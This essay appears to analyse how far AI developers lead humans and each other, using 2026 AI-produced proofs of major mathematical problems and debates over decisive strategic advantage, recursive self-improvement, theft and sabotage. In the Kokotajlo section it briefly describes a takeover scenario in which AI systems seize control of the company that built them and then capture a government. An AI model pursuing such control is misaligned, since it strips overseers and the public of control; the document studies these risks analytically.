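The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it stays smooth forever or can *blow up*, meaning that the equations give part of the fluid infinite speed after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The rules accept a proof of blow-up in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, although most mathematicians study fluids without one.

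On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of blow-up that an internal AI system had produced. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reprints part of the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, so they set the system to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The copies wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on this problem alone, which would have cost about 6.5 million dollars at Astra's public prices.

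The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was doing this work in his own time. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with models from both companies, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published proofs of blow-up under a smooth force for three simpler sets of equations. The last of these was the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao judged on 7 September that the pair were close enough that finishing looked feasible.

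OpenAI's head start over Buckmaster and Alpöge was probably weeks or months. On 20 November the pair claimed a stronger result, blow-up with no outside force, which would also answer the Clay question. That was eleven weeks after OpenAI's system had finished, but by then the pair knew that blow-up under a force was possible, so the gap is closer to a catch-up time than to a head start. The claim was still unconfirmed in late November. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

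It is harder to say how far ahead OpenAI was of mathematicians without AI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped force could make a fluid break down, and both teams built on that work. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told AFP that the AI was "following in the footsteps of other mathematicians" (*What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, The Straits Times, 2026). The idea was public, but few people were pursuing it, so it might have taken some years for anyone to reach the result without AI.

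Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It adds that the two proofs differ significantly, and that its own system proved blow-up for the Euler equations without any force. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI effort, called Buckmaster's allegations about how the company had treated the pair "false and inflammatory".

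Whatever the truth about the drafts, the rumour alone was enough to start a search. The rumour was partly wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They kept their August breakthrough to themselves for just over two weeks before OpenAI heard something, and within five days OpenAI had gone further than they had. Willison compares this with computer security, where news that a program has an unrepaired flaw can now be enough for others to find it with AI agents. In the model's terms, the leak that a result existed raised the rivals' chance of discovery from almost nothing to certainty in a few days. Rivals with large amounts of computing power can make use of such a leak only if their systems are capable of finding the result.

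A computer had checked the Lean version of OpenAI's proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) soon showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it does not correspond to the proof OpenAI had written in ordinary mathematical language. They argue that translating mathematics faithfully into a language like Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the written proof has less support than the announcement implied.

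### Yang–Mills theory and ten Balabans

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory is consistent and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part. Five outside physicists whom the company had convened said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean code, which they had checked against the problem. They did not publish the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

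The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". This is Merton's point about the number and ability of the people working on a problem. Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacle, but it was very complicated, and too few people were both able and willing to complete it.

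If Witten is right, the discovery delay was about thirty years. A delay that long also suggests that human mathematicians had a low chance of finishing the proof in any given year. If they had had a 10 per cent chance a year since 1990, there would have been only about a 2 per cent chance that it would still be open in 2026. With a 3 per cent chance a year, there would have been about a 33 per cent chance. An AI system that found the proof could thus easily have been decades ahead of people without such tools, but its head start over another company with a similar system would be far shorter.

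Witten expects the second part of the problem to take much longer, because nobody has done for it what Balaban did for the first. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The second part would be a useful test of whether these systems can only finish programmes that people have begun.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, and of a more general version. He made the proof with an internal version of Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper.

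Alpöge had chosen the approach. He started from a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and steered the search towards a case that resembled it. The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov for an easier relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method uses a quantity called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain would have to be $\sqrt{X}$ steps long. According to the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found this idea so surprising that he thought it would astonish other mathematicians, and said that near the end Claude had "far outpaced" him.

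The verification is stronger than for Navier–Stokes. On 21 November the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted every step (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). There was no separate written proof that the code might fail to match. A few days later Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked by 26 November (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). A physics student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, but experts have not accepted her argument.

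Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein's written account of its ideas ran to 265 pages in late November and still lacked several steps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by the start of December whether to award its prize, and that the institute's president told the BBC the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era".

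Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Vakil posted the draft about a year earlier than planned because Alpöge had announced his proof. Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission. A future list of multiples might record these as two proofs on the same day, which would be misleading.

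The size of the head start depends heavily on Masullo's draft. His former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If Masullo can repair them, Claude and Alpöge were perhaps a year or two ahead of a man working mostly alone. If he cannot, nobody else is known to have been close by hand.

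Forecasts made before the announcement suggest a longer lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Those dates would make the proof nine or 24 years early. They are poor estimates of a head start, though, because the forecasters were guessing when anyone would solve the problem, with or without AI, and were badly wrong. OpenAI was also trying to solve it. In September it had aimed its internal model at every open Millennium problem, and in October it published progress towards this one.

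### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each group settled one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. Leaving out failed attempts, the results together took the equivalent of 1,100 to 2,200 hours of that thinking, or seven to thirteen weeks for one copy running day and night.

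The simple model predicted this pattern for a leader that works on many problems at once. OpenAI would not have needed to be far ahead on any one problem to hold several hundred results that nobody else had. In September it had said that its model solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. At 100 a month, a company four months ahead of its rivals would hold about 400 results that they lacked.

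Nobody knows how many of the 372 groups other people would have reached within a year or two. Most of the results have no case like Masullo's for comparison. The release also made it impossible to find out, because anyone working on these problems can now read the answers. Before publishing, a developer could directly measure the rediscovery rate for AI systems by asking a rival to run its own model on the same problems, with neither side seeing the other's proofs.

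The quality of the results was also uncertain. Many came with Lean code, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet run the full checks on many of them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

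The FrontierMath Erdős set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, contains 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, in a run with a fixed budget. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 9 per cent, because Astra is a weaker model and the problems and budgets differ. But both figures show that a system can solve famous problems and still fail on most of the open problems it attempts. The success rate also depends on which problems in the set are ready to be solved.

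Almost none of these proofs gives its discoverer much power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the Navier–Stokes problem "important but useless", and Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work. One exception might be OpenAI's claimed disproof, in October, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast programs can solve certain problems. But proving that faster programs may exist is still far from producing a useful one.

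Mathematics also suits a fast thinker unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in hours, whereas testing Penadés's hypothesis took experiments on bacteria. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI systems better. Understanding AI suggests that the same ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, because the two results from biology are much more modest than the proofs but also predate the November models.

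| Result | What the system had to go on | Closest rivals | Likely head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| How phage-inducible islands spread | Background and a 2023 paper with most of the answer | Imperial College, which already had it | None over Imperial, and at most two years over publication |
| New enzyme system | The Copenhagen group's findings, by its own account | The Copenhagen group | None, if its account is right |
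| Navier–Stokes blow-up | A human programme several years old, and a rumour | Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also used AI | Weeks or months over them, perhaps years over people without AI |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Balaban's methods from the 1980s | None known | Possibly decades over people without AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's choice of approach, and earlier number theory | Masullo, if he can repair his draft | A year or two over Masullo, otherwise unknown |

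In all five cases, the system's users or earlier researchers had supplied an important part of the result, so the cases are weak evidence about machines that choose their own problems. They are better evidence that there is a lot of half-finished work that capable systems can now complete much faster than people would have.

### How long one developer stays ahead of the next

A head start over human scientists may last years, while a lead over other AI companies lasts only weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also finds that the top position changes hands after a median of about seven weeks.

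If the chance of losing the top position were the same every week, a median of seven weeks would give a developer about an 8 per cent chance of holding it for six months and less than a 1 per cent chance of holding it for a year. By that standard, a long lead in general capability would be a clear break with recent experience. However, the assumption favours the followers, because a leader whose models sped up its own research would find its position easier to keep over time.

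The seven weeks measure how long a leader stays in front, not how far ahead it is. Two companies that release new models in alternate months could swap places for years while their research stayed almost level. The four months are closer to a lead measured in time, but they show how long catching up takes when the makers of open models can study what the leaders sell, read what they publish and hire their former employees. A company that kept its best model to itself would remove some of that help.

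### What public releases hide

Both measurements compare models that companies have released. OpenAI told reporters that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI was using that model by 1 September, two days before it began to release Astra, and had still not released the internal model on 6 October, when it published the 722 manuscripts. Throughout those five weeks, anyone comparing the companies' public models would have seen Astra as OpenAI's best.

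Alpöge likewise used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann proof. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the real gap between two companies is larger or smaller than the public one. If the leader holds its newest model back for three months and the follower for one, the true lead is two months longer than the gap between releases. If the follower holds its model back longer than the leader does, the true lead is shorter, and the follower may even be ahead.

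Companies can withhold results as well as models. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof without showing it. Alpöge wrote that his announcement's timing was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leaders. OpenAI's results became public after weeks rather than years, mostly because the companies wanted credit. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as a form of marketing for the two firms, and a result brings prestige only if it is published. A company would not have this reason to reveal a result whose value lay in secret use.

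Companies that sell AI tools may also learn what their customers are working on. OpenAI denies using Buckmaster's drafts, but the dispute has made other mathematicians wary. Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without credit. Understanding AI argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was finished. Secrecy would reduce leaks to the leader but also slow people who depend on one another's unfinished work, as the war slowed American biochemists.

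### Whether AI has sped up AI research

A lead would be most likely to grow if AI systems made their own developers faster. Anthropic looked for this and said in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up of its research that it could attribute to AI. A twofold speed-up would mean making a year's progress in six months.

Anthropic's staff had reported much larger gains in their own output, but Amdahl's law explains how these could be consistent with a smaller overall speedup. If AI makes half of research work four times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try, research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast.

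The finding deserves some weight because a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to report a large effect. It also has a reason to avoid reporting one, since regulators and the public would worry if its systems had doubled the speed of their own development. Outsiders can't check the finding because it depends on Anthropic's judgment of how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly. More computing power, more staff and better tools all arrived at the same time, making AI's effect harder to isolate.

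Even a speed-up of less than twofold could be important. A company working 1.5 times as fast would make eighteen months of progress in a year and gain six months on rivals without such help. But its rivals have similar systems, and if every developer works 1.5 times as fast, a four-month lead shrinks to less than three months because the followers cover the same ground sooner. The speed-up widens a lead only to the extent that the leader's models are better than those its rivals can use, and outsiders can't see that difference when companies keep models internal.

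The finding also describes the situation only as of September. Two months later, an internal version of Claude contributed the decisive steps to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some work on improving AI models resembles that kind of mathematics, with clear goals and quick tests, so a model that good at mathematics might speed it up considerably. Researchers would still have to wait for training runs, so progress in mathematics shows only that one part of the research could now go much faster.

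## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

Whether a lead of months could be decisive depends on how fast technology is changing. At ordinary rates of progress, such a lead looks far too short. The best open AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and even a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did not give the United States world domination. But if ten years of ordinary progress took only one year, a party six months ahead would have the equivalent of a five-year lead.

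### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about advanced AI, argued in a 2019 essay that AI Impacts published that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a *soft takeoff*, in which AI improves continuously and many projects share in the progress. Christiano had described such a future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who expect a soft takeoff often conclude that no project could get decisively ahead, because others would always be close behind.

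His evidence came from military history. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time, and estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, 3 years should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and 0.3 years (under four months) when progress is a hundred times as fast.

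Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the 30-year figure is a guess. An army sent back to 1910 would have left its foreign suppliers of oil and ore behind, so it might have run out of fuel before it got far. Better weapons also do not guarantee political control. American forces were decades ahead in most kinds of weapon, but they left Afghanistan after 20 years without defeating the Taliban.

Critics had told Kokotajlo that one project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards the innovations it finds, and can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose that 900 innovations are public, the leading project has hoarded 50 and the next project 30. The leader can then use 950 and its closest rival 930, so the leader is ahead even though the other projects together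 have found far more. The leader also innovates slightly faster because it has more to work with, so the gap grows.

Hoarded technology is useful only if it stays secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common as technological progress sped up, because people and institutions would still be much the same. Britain had tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. With rich backers, it could also survive for some years without selling anything. Google's DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He concluded there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a soft takeoff would give one project, or one AI, the ability to take over the world.

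In his illustration, the leading companies stop publishing, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales cut this lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. His comparison holds only if progress is 30 to 300 times as fast.

### The correction

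Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time.

Suppose a leader has hoarded 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, they need three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress then speeds up tenfold and they gain 1,000 a year, they need less than four months, even though the leader is still 300 ideas ahead.

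Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the lead is still three seconds. The same happens to the projects if each one hoards all its ideas and progresses in proportion to the ideas it has. In practice, even the leader would get most of its ideas from public research. Kokotajlo supposes that the share is 90 per cent, and compares this research to a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

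His other assumption was that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up. If the leader's actual lead shrinks in the same proportion, the speed-up doesn't help it. In the example, the leader has three of the 30 years it needs before the speed-up and 0.3 of the three years it needs afterwards. Both are a tenth of the requirement, or 300 ideas out of 3,000. This is why Kokotajlo says that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

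The time the leader would need to collect the other 2,700 ideas depends on how many of its new ideas are its own rather than public. The table assumes that public ideas arrive at 1,000 a year when progress is ten times as fast and at 10,000 a year when it is a hundred times as fast. It also assumes that the leader keeps all its own ideas secret and that nobody else finds them.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself | Time needed at 10 times the old speed | Time needed at 100 times the old speed |
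|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 6.3 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 3 months |

Losing ideas to rivals could change these results a great deal. If rivals obtained each hoarded idea at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the leader found 30 per cent of its new ideas itself, its hoard would never exceed about 860 ideas at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the hoard would pass 3,000 within ten months, because the leader would find ideas much faster than it lost them.

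That advantage disappears if losses speed up too. If rivals obtained each idea at a rate of 5 a year at the higher speed, the hoard would again level off at about 860. Spies and disloyal employees may still work at human speed, but rivals would rediscover ideas faster if their own research sped up, and AI systems might also speed up hacking. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that technology would speed up more than leaks and spying. Kokotajlo agreed this would help the leader, but was not sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead. He still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

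### Which kind of lead confers power

The calculation above assumes that the years of lead needed for domination shrink exactly as fast as progress accelerates, which nobody has shown. When another reader asked whether power might depend directly on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He said that historical data would help settle the question if they showed the necessary lead shrinking as the yearly number of ideas rose, but he had no such data.

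Whether a lead of months could become decisive probably depends on what the leader does with its ideas. A way of breaking into computers works as soon as it is ready, so the leader needs only enough ideas to defeat its rivals' present defences. An arsenal takes time to build, so the leader also needs enough time to build one before its rivals do. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures a leader's catch-up time as the number of months it could stop work and still be ahead. The follower in the paper starts six months behind. This measure suits arsenals better than break-ins, because we can infer little from a six-month lead about how much damage the leader could do in one day.

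Counting ideas also gives them all equal weight. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a broad advantage across many fields from an overwhelming one in a single important field. A leader might need 3,000 ideas to be 30 years ahead in everything, but the right 50 might be enough to make its rivals' main defence useless. The participant expected different capabilities to advance in bursts, which would make a narrow advantage easier to gain and to lose.

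### Nations and companies

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same was true of a company.

His objection was mainly about money. A company that hoards its technology would fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the proceeds on more research. If computing power is what matters, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending. A government could hoard more easily, because it can tax the companies that sell AI and spend the money on a secret project that sells nothing.

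The leader's size also matters. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to double only twice. A 30-year lead is therefore a much larger advantage for a great power than for one company.

Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism helped by better technology. He imagined this happening after AI systems that the company had built or bought had taken control of the company. He thinks small groups have often taken over large ones. He also thinks progress could be very uneven, and that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.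 In the table above, that share would be enough within a few years only at the higher speed. But the table leaves out the extra speed the leader would gain from its own hoard, which could shorten the time considerably.

He has since become less interested in decisive strategic advantage than in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disaster even if nobody can yet conquer the world. A leader could cause a point of no return with a smaller lead.

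A lead might also become permanent through the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out two opposing views. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead in human-level AI wears away. In the other, the leader reinvests its profits in better AI and wider use of it, so the gap keeps growing. A post with the same title points out that the model behind this work covers only two blocs, which leaves out third countries and alliances. The model also tracks income rather than military power, so a bloc with a growing lead in income might still be unable to dominate the other by force.

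### A century of progress in a decade

This depends on progress becoming much faster. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the broader claim that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

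Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, AI's research workforce would grow 25-fold a year. They expect AI to match total human research effort within about 20 years, and perhaps much sooner.

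They then calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. This allows for new ideas getting harder to find and for researchers working at the same time partly duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which would bring over 300 years of progress. Diminishing returns are severe in this model, since that growth is nearly 17,000 times the 600-fold increase but brings only about three times as much progress.

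The weakest part of the argument is its allowance for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the need for equipment and physical tests raises the necessary effort tenfold, which their scenario can easily supply. But if experiments take up 20 per cent of research time and cannot be shortened, Amdahl's law implies that research could go at most five times as fast, producing no more than 50 years of progress in a decade. A century of progress in a decade would require cutting that share to 10 per cent or less.

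One reply is that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some tests with simulations, and put enormous thought into making each remaining experiment useful. These methods are good reasons to expect experiments to take a smaller share of research time than they do now. The point about averages is less relevant to a contest for power, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not compensate for slow progress in weapons.

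Some military technologies would be very sensitive to such a speed-up. OpenAI imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would have reached a level otherwise expected 50 years after that submarine's planned retirement. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that nobody can find. A country that could find all its rivals' submarines while hiding its own would have a dangerous advantage, but it would first have to put the new sensors in the oceans.

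Political decisions would not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. On the same scale, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would have lasted about five months. The United States would have had much less time to build bombs and decide how to use them, and the Soviet government much less time to respond.

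### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The most direct way for a lead to grow is for AI systems to improve AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all the work of human AI researchers while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would make these systems more capable or able to run on less compute, and they would then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

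The feedback accelerates progress if doubling the research effort more than doubles the performance of the software. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and conclude that this condition probably holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds at roughly even. In their example of how the feedback could fail, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which then achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains keep shrinking until progress fades.

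Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating by itself if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. This depends on three quantities multiplied together. One is how much software efficiency grows when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. Another is how strongly an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, responds to efficiency, and they estimate this at about 6.5. The last, $x$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if

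$$1\times x\times 6.5>1,$$

so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the actual gain in output at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold gain is very likely overstated, but 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the team says the gain per point has been rising.

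On these figures, the feedback has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, since $0.087\times 6.5$ is about 0.56. But progress could speed up a great deal before the feedback became self-sustaining. If all these quantities stayed constant, steady progress in software would be $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3, times as fast as the growth in staff and chips would produce without feedback. If the product were 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast.

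The estimates are rough. Two of the researchers who produced them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have not published how much they spend on running AI for their own research, one of the most important missing figures. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

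Several things could stop an acceleration in AI R&D soon after it started. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents with robots that help to pick apples, and cite several prominent researchers who think the agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and his co-authors add that AI may improve only part of a process, so the rest would limit progress. New software may also need more chips to work well, so a company with better ideas but too few chips could stall while a rival with more chips caught up.

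Narrow abilities, such as improving AI software, are different from the broad abilities that affect the economy. AI might improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can easily check, including programming and mathematics, and more slowly at others. A company could then be far ahead in AI research without gaining a comparable lead in weapons or industry.

If feedback did become strong, Kokotajlo's original calculation could be nearly right. Suppose one company enters a period of very fast progress four months before its closest rival, and both rely mainly on their own ideas and models, as in his comparison with two cars. The rival stays four months behind. At ten times the ordinary speed, that lead equals a little over three years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times it equals 33 years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), proponents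 of a rapid takeoff think such fast progress could happen inside AI laboratories before AI had much effect on the economy, so outsiders might not notice in time.

Training time would limit what the leader could gain. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each new generation of AI could take months to train, and that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once. If training took three months, a four-month lead would allow time for little more than one generation. They expect better software to make training and experiments faster, but the leader would have to find those improvements early in its lead to benefit much from them.

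### Designs that someone still has to build

A leader would have to build a new weapon, not just design it, before it could help win a war. Even AI systems that were better than humans at everything might not speed up technological progress much, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), because developers would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations.

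Construction delays the leader's advantage without necessarily shortening it. If each side needs two years to build a weapon after designing it, a leader that finishes its design four months early also finishes its first weapon four months early. But its rival has those two years to notice the work, steal the design or prepare a defence. The leader then has the weapon to itself for only four months, and may not be able to make many in that time. Even at the rate Groves expected in 1945, the United States could have made only 28 atomic bombs in four months, less than a quarter of what its planners wanted.

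The leader would gain much more if it could also build faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human workers at first and later to control robots that build more robots and factories. They think this would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. A lead of months might therefore end before the leader's factories were any better than its rivals'. Cyberattacks don't require factories, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives cyberspace as an example of a domain where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

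The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, faster progress in AI laboratories would do little to speed this up. The argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and most companies, but less so for a government or AI developer that has a lead and wants to gain power. It could use its best systems for a few military or political projects without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

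Slow adoption would hold back rivals as well. If a rival government needed a year to change its defences after learning of a new kind of attack, a leader could exploit its whole four-month lead before the defences changed. But the leader's own armed forces would also have to learn to use and trust the new systems. Slow adoption therefore helps the leader only if it can act without relying on many of its own institutions.

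### Theft, alliances and sabotage

Rivals could steal the leader's work. An AI model is a file, so a rival that copied it would gain all the abilities the leader had spent years building into it. The rival would need enough chips to run the model, but could then use it for its own research. A successful theft would shrink the lead to whatever the leader discovered afterward.

Rivals could also pool their research. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and five followers each have 100 that nobody else has. If the followers share everything, each gains 400 ideas and then has 500 that the leader lacks. Kokotajlo thought such alliances would be difficult because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. The members would also have to keep their shared results from the leader. Christiano disagreed that an alliance had to be small and secretive, and expected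 it to look much like the present world economy, in which companies trade technology.

The most drastic response to a rival's lead would be sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think each state would hold back because it expected sabotage.

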